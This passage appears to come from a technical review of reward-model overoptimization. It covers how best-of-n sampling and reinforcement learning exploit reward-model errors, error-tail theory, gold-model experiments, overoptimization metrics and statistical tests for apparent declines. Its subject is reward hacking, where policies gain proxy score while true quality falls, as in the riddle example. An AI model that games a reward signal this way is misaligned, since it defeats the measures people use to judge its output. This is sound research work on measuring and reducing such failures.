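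*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves a similar bound for verifiers that accept or reject answers instead of scoring them. When the system submits a random accepted answer, false positives lower its success rate by at most n times the false-positive rate, compared with a verifier that accepts the same correct answers and no wrong ones. At n = 10, a false-positive rate of 0.1% lowers the success rate by at most one percentage point, so a test at that budget could hardly distinguish the two verifiers.

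Gui and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that no finite pool can certify a curve beyond its own size. For any Q, any pool size and any tolerance, there is another Q whose curve stays within the tolerance up to that size and then returns to the level of a random draw. With 256 answers per prompt and a tolerance of one point, the two Qs need to differ only in the top 1/25,600 of the ranking. About 99 in 100 such pools would contain no answer from that region. Any belief that a curve keeps rising past the largest tested n therefore has to rest on an assumption about the reward model's errors, though the result doesn't make a later decline likely.

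### Error tails and extrapolation

The simplest such assumption is that the score equals true reward plus an independent error. Suppose correct responses have true reward 1, wrong ones have true reward 0, and half of the responses are correct. A correct response with score s then has an error of s − 1, and a wrong one has an error of s. If f is the density of the error, the odds that a response with score s is correct are f(s − 1)/f(s).

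At extreme scores, the probability that a response is correct depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. The table gives this probability under four assumptions about the errors. In the first three columns, the errors have scale 1. In the last column, they are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 for correct responses and 2 for wrong ones.

| Score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | Gaussian, wider for wrong responses |
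|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% | 69% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% | 45% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | under 0.1% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% | under 0.1% |

The four are similar at a score of 1 but differ greatly at much higher scores. Gui and colleagues prove the general versions for any bounded true reward.

With Gaussian errors, each further unit of error is much less likely than the one before, so a very high score is strong evidence of a good response. Q rises towards the maximum without ever falling. Extrapolating to larger budgets is safe under this assumption, but the gains come slowly. Increasing the number of draws from 100 to 10,000 raises the typical largest error only from about 2.5 to 3.9 standard deviations.

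Laplace errors become rarer at a constant rate as they get larger, so beyond a certain point a higher score gives no further information. The curve rises quickly to a plateau, where more responses don't help but do no harm.

When errors are heavy-tailed, as in the Student-t distribution, each further increase in an error's size makes it rarer by a smaller factor. An extreme score then mostly indicates an extreme error, which good and bad responses are about equally likely to have. As the budget grows, Q returns to its average, and so does the curve. If any budget beats random selection, the best budget is therefore finite. For the set-up in the table, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best budget is n = 11 with 3 degrees of freedom and n = 5 with 1 degree of freedom, which gives a heavier tail.

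Gui and colleagues' simulations show that a limited range of budgets can be misleading. They drew 20,000 sets of up to 512 candidates for each combination of error type and correlation between score and true reward. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the curve turned down at all six correlations they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. Over that range, it was indistinguishable from a Gaussian curve that rises forever.

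A higher correlation delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from n = 12 to n = 32. A reward model with a high correlation and heavy-tailed errors can therefore lead at small budgets, but one with a lower correlation and Gaussian errors must eventually overtake it, because the first model's curve returns to the average while the second's approaches the maximum.

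In the table's last column, errors are no longer independent of quality. The tails are Gaussian, but almost all of the highest scores belong to wrong responses because their errors have a wider spread. Rank accuracy is still 67%. Gui and colleagues prove that, with Gaussian errors whose spread depends on true reward, if one level of true reward has wider errors than all the others, the curve ends at that level. In their simulations with wider errors for worse responses, the curve turned down at four of six correlations, and in the worst case best-of-512 did worse than a random draw. One of the four declining cases had a rank accuracy of 83%. If errors are wider for better responses, the curve rises towards the maximum.

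Light tails are therefore reassuring only if errors don't depend on quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, had proved related results for a true reward with no upper limit. They modelled optimization as keeping only responses whose score exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, average true reward grows without limit if the errors are independent and have sufficiently light tails, but falls back to its starting level if the tails are heavy enough. Their light-tail condition for this model excludes Laplace errors, which give the plateau in the bounded case.

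Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two real reward models on 30,000 random token strings and 16,000 chat-model responses. The score distributions were mostly bell-shaped, with one ambiguous case on the random strings. When they searched for high-scoring strings, they found only modest scores, on text that the chat model would almost never write. They concluded that the reward models' errors are probably light-tailed, but said that independence seems not to hold in practice. The score distribution alone can't settle the matter, because it doesn't show whether the highest-scoring responses are correct or wrong.

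For right-or-wrong tasks, Gui and colleagues recommend looking at the scores of wrong responses separately, to see how quickly these responses become rarer as the score rises. This is more informative, but it is still limited by the size of the pool. They prove that if even a tiny share of responses receives heavy-tailed errors, the curve must eventually return to the average, because those responses come to dominate the extreme scores. A smaller share only delays the return. A plot from a few hundred answers per prompt can miss those responses completely, so the fitted tail supports extrapolating at most a little beyond the pool.

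### Reinforcement learning needs a different account

None of these formulas carries over directly to reinforcement learning, where the distances between scores matter as well as their order. A reward model that ranks every response correctly is the best choice for best-of-n at every budget, but *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can be a poor choice for training a policy. If its scores for the policy's likely responses are nearly equal, the training signal is weak and true reward rises slowly. The lower bound on the time needed for a given gain is proportional to the variance of those scores raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the bound tenfold.

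Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can raise true reward arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each possible response. In experiments on language models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found the same dependence on variance. A comparison after a fixed number of training steps can thus favour the less accurate reward model because the policy improves faster under it, whereas a longer run gives its errors more time to affect the result. The comparison also depends on the starting policy, since the same reward model may separate one policy's likely responses well and another's hardly at all.

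## Experiments that optimize against a reward model with a simulated true reward

Theory shows that the ranking of two reward models can reverse, but not whether this happens in practice. Many experiments on this question use a large reward model in place of people and treat its score as the true reward.

### How the design works

Gao and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments. Their simulated true reward is a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, trained on human preferences in an earlier OpenAI project. A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these labels to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the resulting responses with the gold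 model.

The optimization doesn't use the gold model, so the gold score can fall while the proxy score rises. The gold model is also larger than every proxy, which imitates how human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the starting policy averages zero on every curve.

### Two fitted forms

With d = √KL, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas describe the gold score R well:

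best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants, fitted separately for each method.

Gao and colleagues found these forms by trying alternatives rather than deriving them. They chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and its predictions of the gold scores held up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning form can't be correct near zero, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives fitted or extrapolated less well.

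Dividing the best-of-n form by d gives α − βd, the gain per unit of distance. This gain starts at α and falls by β with each unit of distance, so true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to the proxy's failures on responses unlike its training data. Random noise in the scores lowers α instead.

β falls smoothly under both methods as proxies get larger, and Gao and colleagues interpret this as growing robustness. α also follows a roughly logarithmic trend in proxy size for best-of-n, but a single α fits all sizes for reinforcement learning.

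These forms determine when two curves can cross. For best-of-n, the gain per unit of distance is a straight line in d, and two such lines cross at most once, at

d = (α₁ − α₂)/(β₁ − β₂).

Two proxies' curves cross at a positive distance only if one proxy has both the higher α and the higher β. That proxy leads at small budgets and trails at large ones. Since β falls with size, a smaller proxy could lead early only if it had the higher α. Gao and colleagues report no such case, and write that larger reward models gave better gold scores overall.

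For reinforcement learning, sharing one α makes all the fitted curves meet at d = 1, or 1 nat, because log d is zero there. Smaller proxies rank first below 1 nat, but the formula is least reliable that close to the origin. The order reverses at 1 nat and does not change again.

These experiments are therefore evidence that proxies of different sizes separate as the budget grows, but not that their ranking changes. The fitted forms also let two curves cross at most once, whereas best-of-n theory allows more crossings, so a fitted curve could miss a reversal in the raw data.

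### The same KL under two optimizers

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n because each step changes a policy that earlier steps have already changed, whereas best-of-n only samples from the starting policy. If the tenfold difference in Lambert's summary held along the whole curve, 6 nats of reinforcement learning would be comparable to best-of-4. Best-of-n takes about 1,000 draws to reach 6 nats.

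A shared KL axis is misleading when reward models are tested with different optimization methods. Suppose one laboratory tests reward model A with best-of-n and another tests reward model B with reinforcement learning, both up to 6 nats. If A's curve declines and B's doesn't, the reason may be that less optimization was applied to B. KL is more useful for comparisons within one method. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy, and true reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, although the larger policy gained less.

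Another option is to plot the gold score against the proxy's own score. The curves for the two methods then look much more alike, though reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and peaks at a higher gold score. This axis helps to compare optimizers on one reward model, but it is less useful for comparing reward models because their scores have no common unit. Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's scores using labels from the gold model, which is possible only when such labels exist.

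Studies also estimate KL differently. For reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimization (PPO), *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* uses half the squared log-ratio between the new and old policies, because the plain log-ratio is noisy and can be negative. The two estimates agree when the policy has changed little. But if every response the new policy gives were e¹⁰ times as likely as before, the KL would be 10 nats, while the squared estimate would be 50 if applied to whole responses. Large KL values from different studies may therefore not be comparable, even for the same algorithm.

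### Five reward models from one recipe

Reward models can differ in robustness even when their size and training data are the same. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports on five reward models of 44 million parameters, trained on the same labels with the same settings. They differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the true reward. Best-of-n ran up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 GPU-hours.

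The five reward models had similar validation losses (average errors on held-out comparisons), and the small differences did not predict which would overoptimize. Some models overoptimized even though the one with the highest loss did not. The curves must therefore separate at large budgets. They may also cross, but only if one of the declining models was ahead before its decline, and the paper's commentary on the individual curves gives no budget at which the order changes.

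This result seems to conflict with weak evidence from Gao and colleagues that reward models with equal validation loss do equally well at n = 1,000, whatever their size and training data. Both results could be right. Gao and colleagues averaged most of their points over several seeds, and they compared reward models across sizes and datasets, where validation loss varies widely. Validation loss varies little within one recipe, so other differences, such as errors on the highest-scoring responses, may matter more there. An evaluator who trains only one reward model per method may therefore mistake a lucky seed for a better method.

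The paper's main experiments combine the five reward models into ensembles. In one version, where a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, best-of-n overoptimized against the average of the five scores, but not against the lowest score or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Yet at n = 12,500 the three ensembles had almost the same win rate against single reward models, at 57.8%, 58.3% and 58.2%, with standard deviations of about one point. The three look equally robust from these win rates alone, even though results with the averaging ensemble were already getting worse as n grew.

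### Kim and colleagues: one number per curve

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, reduced each curve to a single number so that they could compare 14 public reward models. They fitted the best-of-n form of Gao and colleagues twice for each reward model, once to true reward, giving a curve f, and once to the reward model's own score, giving a curve g. Their degree of overoptimization is

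γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx,

where x is √KL and k is the end of the tested range. A γ of zero means that the score tracks true reward at every budget, and larger values are worse.

Kim and colleagues measured γ on 500 high-school mathematics problems with up to 1,024 answers per problem, for two policies. They defined true reward in two ways, as a gold reward model's score and as whether the answer was correct. Each reward model had to score more than 500,000 answers, so they looked for a benchmark that would predict γ with less computation.

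γ agreed closely with the accuracy of best-of-64. On the same 500 problems this agreement is partly built in, because γ comes from best-of-n on those problems. Results on 390 problems from Chinese college entrance exams and from PPO training are better tests. The relationship was also strong on the exam problems. For PPO, r² was above 0.7, which means that a straight line in γ accounted for over 70% of the variation in the trained policies' accuracy.

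One drawback of γ as a measure of robustness is that it can differ between two reward models that always select the same responses. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so compressing a reward model's highest scores would change g, and therefore γ, without changing the selected responses or f. Like any area summary, γ also discards the shape of the curve, so a gap at small budgets can produce the same value as a gap at large budgets.

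#### Which benchmarks predict it

Kim and colleagues compared 16 benchmark designs. Each measures how well a reward model ranks correct solutions above incorrect ones, but they differ in where the solutions come from and how the rankings are scored. Average scoring takes the mean over all pairs. Strict scoring counts a problem as passed only if every correct solution outranks every incorrect one. The table gives the r² between the benchmark result and γ for eight of the designs, with correct answers as the true reward.

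| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Scoring | r², MetaMATH-Mistral-7B policy | r², Llama-3-8B-Instruct policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 written by a person | 1 from a GPT-4 without preference training | Single pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from a GPT-4 without preference training | Single pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from a randomly chosen model | Single pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
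| 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution | 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution | Average | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from various models | Average | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 9 from various models | Strict | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 3 from various models | 3 from various models | Average | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 3 from various models | 3 from various models | Strict | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first row follows the mathematics part of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, and its result barely predicts γ. This is partly because the human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written versions 407, so a reward model could separate many pairs by length without checking the mathematics. The fourth row follows RM-Bench, another benchmark, which varies the style of a single solution. This design predicts γ less well than designs that draw on several models, whose mistakes are more diverse.

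The advantage of strict scoring fits the theory of best-of-n. Ordinary rank accuracy corresponds to n = 2. In the strict test, the reward model must score one correct solution above nine incorrect ones, so it fails if even one incorrect solution is overrated enough to rank first. Best-of-n at large budgets also fails when a single overrated mistake outranks the correct solutions.

Kim and colleagues also tested the approach outside mathematics, with nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. On programming tasks, a benchmark with three correct and three incorrect responses from various models predicted results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench did. On safety prompts, it also had the highest rank correlation, above 0.6, but its r² was not significant.

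#### Why the closest match to γ did less well with PPO

Benchmark designs that predicted γ better generally also predicted PPO results better, but only up to a point. One design with an r² near 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74 for PPO accuracy, while another exceeded 0.83. Kim and colleagues explain that best-of-n depends on the reward model ranking the best response first, whereas PPO depends more on a stable training signal than on an exact ranking. PPO results also depend on the algorithm's settings. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmark designers should use γ as a check rather than a target.

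The explanation is plausible, but the drop is weak evidence. Because PPO takes so much compute, Kim and colleagues ran it with only ten reward models for one policy and nine for the other. With ten models, a 95% confidence interval around an r² of 0.74 runs from about 0.25 to 0.93. The comparison between designs is somewhat more reliable than this interval suggests, because both were tested on the same reward models. Even so, a γ measured with best-of-n can't replace a curve measured under reinforcement learning.

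### Reward models that look robust because they teach slowly

A curve over training steps can make a poor reward model look robust. When the reward model gives responses nearly equal scores, the policy learns slowly, so true reward has little time to fall during the test. Best-of-n curves avoid this problem.

Razin and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts how fast true reward rises during training, using a public reward model as the true reward. They compressed its scores without changing their order, which produced a reward model with perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. A proxy that ranked 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly had a variance of 0.63. True reward rose much more slowly under the perfectly accurate model than under less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance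 and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

For the first couple of passes, even the uncompressed true reward, with a variance of 0.26, did worse as a training signal than one of the proxies. With longer training, true reward levels off sooner under a proxy and may then fall. No reward model can be more accurate than the true reward, so a test that ranks the true reward below a proxy measures training speed more than robustness.

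The ensemble experiments had the same problem. Policies changed so slowly under 1.3-billion-parameter reward models that the researchers extended training from 3,000 to 6,000 steps. The advantage of ensembles over single reward models was clearer with the longer training.

Plotting true reward against KL answers most of this objection, because it compares policies that have moved equally far from the initial policy, however many steps that took. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward at a lower KL, so the plot shows the advantage of these reward models even when training is slow. Slow training does produce a shorter curve, so if a policy has moved only 3 nats, the comparison has to stop there.

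Plotting scores against KL prevents a similar mistake about KL penalties. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a penalty made the gold score level off earlier in training but did not measurably improve it at any given KL. If scores were plotted against training steps, the penalized run could look more robust, although the penalty had only stopped the policy from moving further from its starting point. Training steps still matter to a developer with a fixed computing budget, but they measure compute use rather than robustness.

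### Replications from 2026

Two recent studies repeat the gold-model design with newer language models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in true reward is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of training comparisons and K is the KL budget. The formula fitted their data with an r² of 97% to 99%, both for best-of-n and for a method that reweights the policy's responses directly. Their theoretical version replaces log M with log(pM), where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

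Under this law, two reward models trained on different amounts of data have nearly the same curve at small KL budgets, so a test there would miss the difference between them. At larger budgets, the one trained on less data levels off while the other continues to rise, and the curves do not cross. More data extends the useful range slowly, since a hundredfold increase adds only log 100, or about 4.6 nats. The formula has a plateau but no decline, so it can't show which reward model would lose more from further optimization.

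*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports curves that cross. Its reward models are judges, language models that read two stories and write which one is better, some immediately and others after reasoning. A 32-billion-parameter "gold" judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the true reward. At each training step, the policy wrote two stories per prompt, a smaller judge picked one, and the update made that story more likely relative to the other. Raychev and colleagues then rated the policies in Elo points, computed from wins and losses in paired comparisons that the gold judge decided.

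Training 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges on gold labels raised their accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. The policy trained under the improved judge reached a higher peak, at 803 points, but by step 460 it had fallen to 501, while the policy trained under the original judge stood at 542. The improved judge therefore ranks higher by peak score but lower by final score. The final gap of 41 points is small, equivalent to winning about 56% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale, but the improved judge's policy had lost about 300 points since its peak. With judges that answer immediately, the trained judge's policy stayed ahead throughout, with a peak of 961 against 476.

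The curves are compared by training step, so they could cross because one judge trained its policy more slowly than the other. The researchers showed each pair to the judge in both orders and dropped pairs on which the two verdicts cancelled out, so an inconsistent judge supplied fewer training examples per step. If the original judge was less consistent, its policy may have moved less by step 460, and the curves might not cross when plotted against KL.

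The study also compared reasoning judges with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at all five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but the other judges produced policies with higher peaks in seven of eight matched comparisons. Some partly trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than their later, more accurate versions. These results show that accuracy on a fixed set of stories is a poor guide to training results, but they don't show the ranking of judges reversing between budgets.

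### Errors in the stand-in

All of these experiments treat the gold model's scores as the truth, including its mistakes. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 against a small proxy returned "A sponge", the standard answer, which the gold model scored 0.48. Best-of-30,000 returned a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55. The gold curve counts this as an improvement, though most people would consider the pothole answer worse.

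Proxies can also learn the gold model's mistakes, because they train on its labels. A policy that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores, so overoptimization appears later than it would with human judges, or not at all. This can also change how proxies rank, because a proxy that copies the gold model's faults more closely looks more robust. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to human feedback.

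This concern applies to Raychev and colleagues' comparison of judges. Their gold judge answers without reasoning and belongs to the same model family as the smaller judges. The smaller judges that also answer without reasoning might do better partly because they share its preferences. The gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but that doesn't show that it is reliable on stories from a heavily optimized policy. A small follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

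Kim and colleagues partly tested whether a gold reward model can stand in for correct answers by calculating γ with each. Across the 16 benchmark designs, the choice changed r² by at most 0.11 for one policy and by less than 0.01 for the other. A strong gold model was therefore an adequate substitute for this purpose in mathematics, though similar correlations across 14 reward models do not guarantee that each curve is right. Creative writing has no answer key, so only people can settle a disagreement between two learned judges.

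## Measurements on fixed pools of answers with known correctness

When a program can check the answers, as with mathematics problems or programming exercises with unit tests, researchers can use those checks instead of a gold reward model. They sample a fixed pool of answers to each prompt, mark every answer right or wrong, and score the same pool with each reward model. The method works for best-of-n but not for reinforcement learning, which would produce answers outside the pool.

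### A whole curve from one set of scores

Suppose a pool holds K answers to a prompt, ranked by score from 1 (lowest) to K. Let c_j be 1 if the answer at rank j is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Best-of-n draws n of the K answers at random and returns the one with the highest rank. The answer at rank j wins if it is drawn and the other n − 1 answers all come from the j − 1 below it, so the expected correctness is

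V(n) = Σ c_j · C(j − 1, n − 1) / C(K, n), summed over j from n to K,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The average over prompts is the effort curve. Gui and colleagues use this formula and note that it is an unbiased estimate of best-of-n for every n up to K. When several answers have the same score, they give each one the average correctness of the group.

In an invented pool of four answers, the lowest-scored and highest-scored are wrong and the middle two are right. The formula gives an accuracy of 50% at n = 1 and n = 2, 25% at n = 3 and 0% at n = 4.

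With a fixed pool of answers, measuring the whole effort curve requires no more scored answers than measuring only the largest budget. A score at n = 32 already requires 32 scored answers per prompt, and the other 31 points on the curve can be calculated from the same scores. Drawing new answers for every budget from 1 to 32 would take 528 answers per prompt.

The curve needs more correctness labels than the score at n = 32, because the score depends only on the answer that the reward model ranks first, while the curve depends on nearly all of the answers. With unit tests the extra labels cost almost nothing, but with human judges they could cost more than everything else. For cases where only people can judge, *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated ratings to predict, before any optimization, how human-judged quality will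 change when a policy moves a small KL distance towards a given proxy. This prediction covers only the start of an effort curve.

A fixed pool also gives more precise estimates at some budgets than at others. At n = 1 the estimate averages all K answers to each prompt, while at n = K it uses only one answer per prompt. The estimate at n = K is therefore usually the noisiest on the curve, with a standard error of up to 2.2 percentage points for 500 prompts.

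### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) released a set of such pools in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, as part of the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark. The prompts come from five existing tests, MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics), GPQA (science), MBPP+ (short Python programs) and IFEval (following instructions that a program can verify). Each prompt has 32 answers, all from one of four language models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B, Claude-3-Haiku or GPT-4o-mini. The set has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers.

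Frick and colleagues discarded prompts on which all 32 answers were right or all were wrong, because no reward model can affect the result there. They also dropped most prompts with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers, partly because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer after nonsensical reasoning. Selection matters most on the remaining prompts, so differences between reward models are larger than on an unfiltered set, and the scores do not estimate success rates in use.

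Frick and colleagues chose 32 answers as a compromise between cost and a serious test of overoptimization. They write that sampling 32 answers moves the policy about as far in KL as PPO training does. This claim is doubtful, since the usual formula gives only 2.5 nats at n = 32 and reinforcement learning can go much further.

They reduce each curve to three numbers: its maximum, its value at n = 32 (the end score), and an error measure. The error measure is the squared difference between the correctness of the selected answer and that of the best answer among the n drawn, averaged over n from 1 to 32.

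Because correctness is either 0 or 1, the squared difference is 1 when the reward model fails to select an available correct answer and 0 otherwise. The error is therefore the average rate of missed correct answers. How often a correct answer is available depends only on the pool, so this error ranks reward models in the same order as the average height of their curves, which is a summary of the area under them.

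### Pairs that the summaries order differently

An appendix to the paper lists the three summaries for 13 learned reward models and a simple verbosity baseline, averaged over the five tasks. In each of the three pairs below, a different summary gives the opposite ranking from the other two.

| Answers written by | Reward model | Missed correct answers (lower is better) | Maximum | End score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
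| Claude-3-Haiku | InternLM2-7B | 25.3% | 56.5% | 46.2% |
| Claude-3-Haiku | Skywork-Gemma-27B | 19.0% | 55.8% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | InternLM2-1.8B | 19.1% | 58.3% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Starling-7B | 19.9% | 57.8% | 51.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Skywork-Llama-8B | 12.6% | 64.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | OffsetBias-8B | 13.3% | 65.3% | 62.9% |

On Claude-3-Haiku's answers, InternLM2-7B has a slightly higher maximum but does much worse on the other two measures. On GPT-4o-mini's answers, InternLM2-1.8B leads on every measure except the end score. On Gemma's answers, Skywork-Llama-8B misses fewer correct answers on average but has the lower maximum and end score.

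Most of these gaps are too small to count as evidence. Each figure is based on about 640 prompts, so the standard error of an end score is about two points. In the first pair, the 0.7-point difference in maximum is well within sampling error, but the 6.7-point difference in end score probably isn't. The two reward models can be treated as tied at their best budgets. Beyond those budgets, InternLM2-7B lost about ten points and Skywork-Gemma-27B lost about three.

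Disagreements are also uncommon. The 13 learned reward models form 78 pairs for each of the four answer-writing models, or 312 in total. By a count from the appendix, the maximum and the end score order 21 of these pairs in opposite ways, and the error measure and the end score do so for 13. Fourteen of the 21 reversals are on Claude-3-Haiku's answers and only one is on Llama-3-8B's, so how often the choice of summary matters depends heavily on which model wrote the answers.

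### Results after real training

Frick and colleagues also tested which measurements predict the outcome of training. They used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to favour the preferred response in each of a fixed set of pairs. The starting model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The preferred response was the one the reward model scored highest, and the rejected response came from a randomly chosen rank.

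They then put the nine trained models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous responses and vote for the better one. From 12,190 votes they calculated a rating for each model. The ratings ran from 1172 to 1216, with 95% intervals of about ten points either way. The untrained model scored 1178, higher than four of the nine trained ones.

The table shows how strongly each measurement correlates with these ratings, calculated from the published tables. The curve summaries are averages over the four models that wrote the answers. PPE rescales each prompt's scores before calculating ROC AUC, which equals rank accuracy within a single prompt. The error measure's sign is reversed so that higher is better for every measurement.

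| Measurement on the pools | Correlation, nine reward models | Correlation without Athene-RM-70B |
|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Rank accuracy | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Maximum | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Missed correct answers | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| End score | 0.45 | −0.01 |

The order matches the paper's conclusion that ROC AUC and rank accuracy predicted the ratings better than the curve summaries did. But nine reward models are too few to rank the measurements reliably. A 95% interval for the correlation of 0.53 runs from about −0.2 to 0.9. Most of the correlation for the curve summaries comes from one model, Athene-RM-70B, which scored best on every measurement and produced the best policy.

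The relationship is loose in individual cases. InternLM2-20B had the second-highest average end score of the nine, but its policy was rated 1173, below the untrained model. InternLM2-7B had the second-lowest end score, but its policy was rated third, at 1204.

The experiment was also a weak test of the curve summaries. Voters judged which response they preferred, while the pools measure correctness. DPO trained on responses that the starting model had already written, so training could not uncover new errors in the reward model. Frick and colleagues say their three summaries may not be relevant to this kind of training but may help with algorithms that carry a higher risk of overoptimization, which they did not test.

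The best predictor in the study was a reward model's accuracy on human preference votes, especially in its weakest prompt categories, where the correlation reached 0.80. This figure is probably somewhat inflated, because it is the highest correlation from many combinations of metric and category tried on the same nine reward models.

### Most apparent peaks are noise

Similarly, the highest point on a measured curve is high partly because of random error, so even a curve that is really flat will usually seem to peak somewhere and then decline.

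Gui and colleagues measured how much this matters on larger pools of their own. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of 500 problems from MATH-500 and 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. Four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it. Of the 16 resulting curves, 13 peaked before n = 256. Taken at face value, this would mean overoptimization is the normal result.

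An ordinary 95% interval is not enough to check such a decline, because it is designed for a comparison chosen in advance, and here the budget was chosen after looking at the data. If ten independent comparisons each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 40%. Points on the same curve are strongly correlated, so the real figure is lower, but it is still above 5%.

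A simultaneous interval covers all the comparisons at once, so it is valid whichever budget turns out to be the peak. Gui and colleagues use a version called max-t, which starts by drawing 2,000 new samples of prompts, keeping all the answers to each prompt together. For each sample, they calculate how far the fall from each budget to the last one differs from the original estimate, measured in standard errors, and keep only the largest difference across budgets. The 95th percentile of these largest differences then replaces the usual 1.96 in calculating the intervals.

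Only one of the 13 declines passed this test. The other 12 were between 0.05 and 1.1 percentage points, and their intervals all included zero. Those 12 curves may still have fallen slightly, but the upper ends of the intervals, which range from 0.9 to 3.6 points, rule out large declines.

Comparisons between reward models need the same care. To show that the ranking of two models reverses between budgets, an evaluator would need simultaneous intervals for the difference between their curves that lie above zero at one budget and below zero at another. These intervals could be fairly narrow because both models score the same answers. Gui and colleagues give intervals only for declines in single curves, and the appendix table in PPE gives no intervals, so the reversals counted above remain unconfirmed.

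### A peak that moved with the input format

Only Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500 showed a decline that passed the test. When Tulu received both the question and the answer, its curve peaked at n = 64 and then hardly changed. When it received only the answer, the curve peaked at n = 4, and by n = 256 correctness had fallen by 6.0 points, with an interval from 3.2 to 8.8. The answers and the reward model's weights were the same in both cases.

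Gui and colleagues used two further formats to test the obvious explanation, that Tulu couldn't judge an answer without its question. One format replaced the question with a fixed note that it had been omitted, and the other paired each answer with the wrong question.

| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Rank accuracy | Peak n | Fall by n = 256, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74.1% | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
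| Question omitted, with a note | 69.8% | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question | 61.3% | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |
| Answer only | 58.1% | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |

Omitting the question did little harm as long as the conversation kept its normal structure. In the answer-only format, the answer was the only message and was labelled as coming from the user instead of the assistant. This change of role may explain much of the failure, though the experiment can't fully separate its effect from that of the missing question.

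An effort curve therefore describes a reward model in a particular input format. Two laboratories that format the same answers differently could report different peaks for the same reward model. The effect also varied between reward models. Skywork's Qwen3-4B model was still improving at n = 256 when it received only the answer.

### Declines on coding tasks

Gui and colleagues also analysed the PPE pools, using 65 combinations of 13 learned reward models and five tasks. For each combination they calculated a tail excess, the share of correct answers among the four highest-scored of the 32 minus the share among all 32. A negative value means that the answers the reward model scores highest are correct less often than average.

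The tail excess was negative in six of the 65 combinations, all of them on the programming task, MBPP+.

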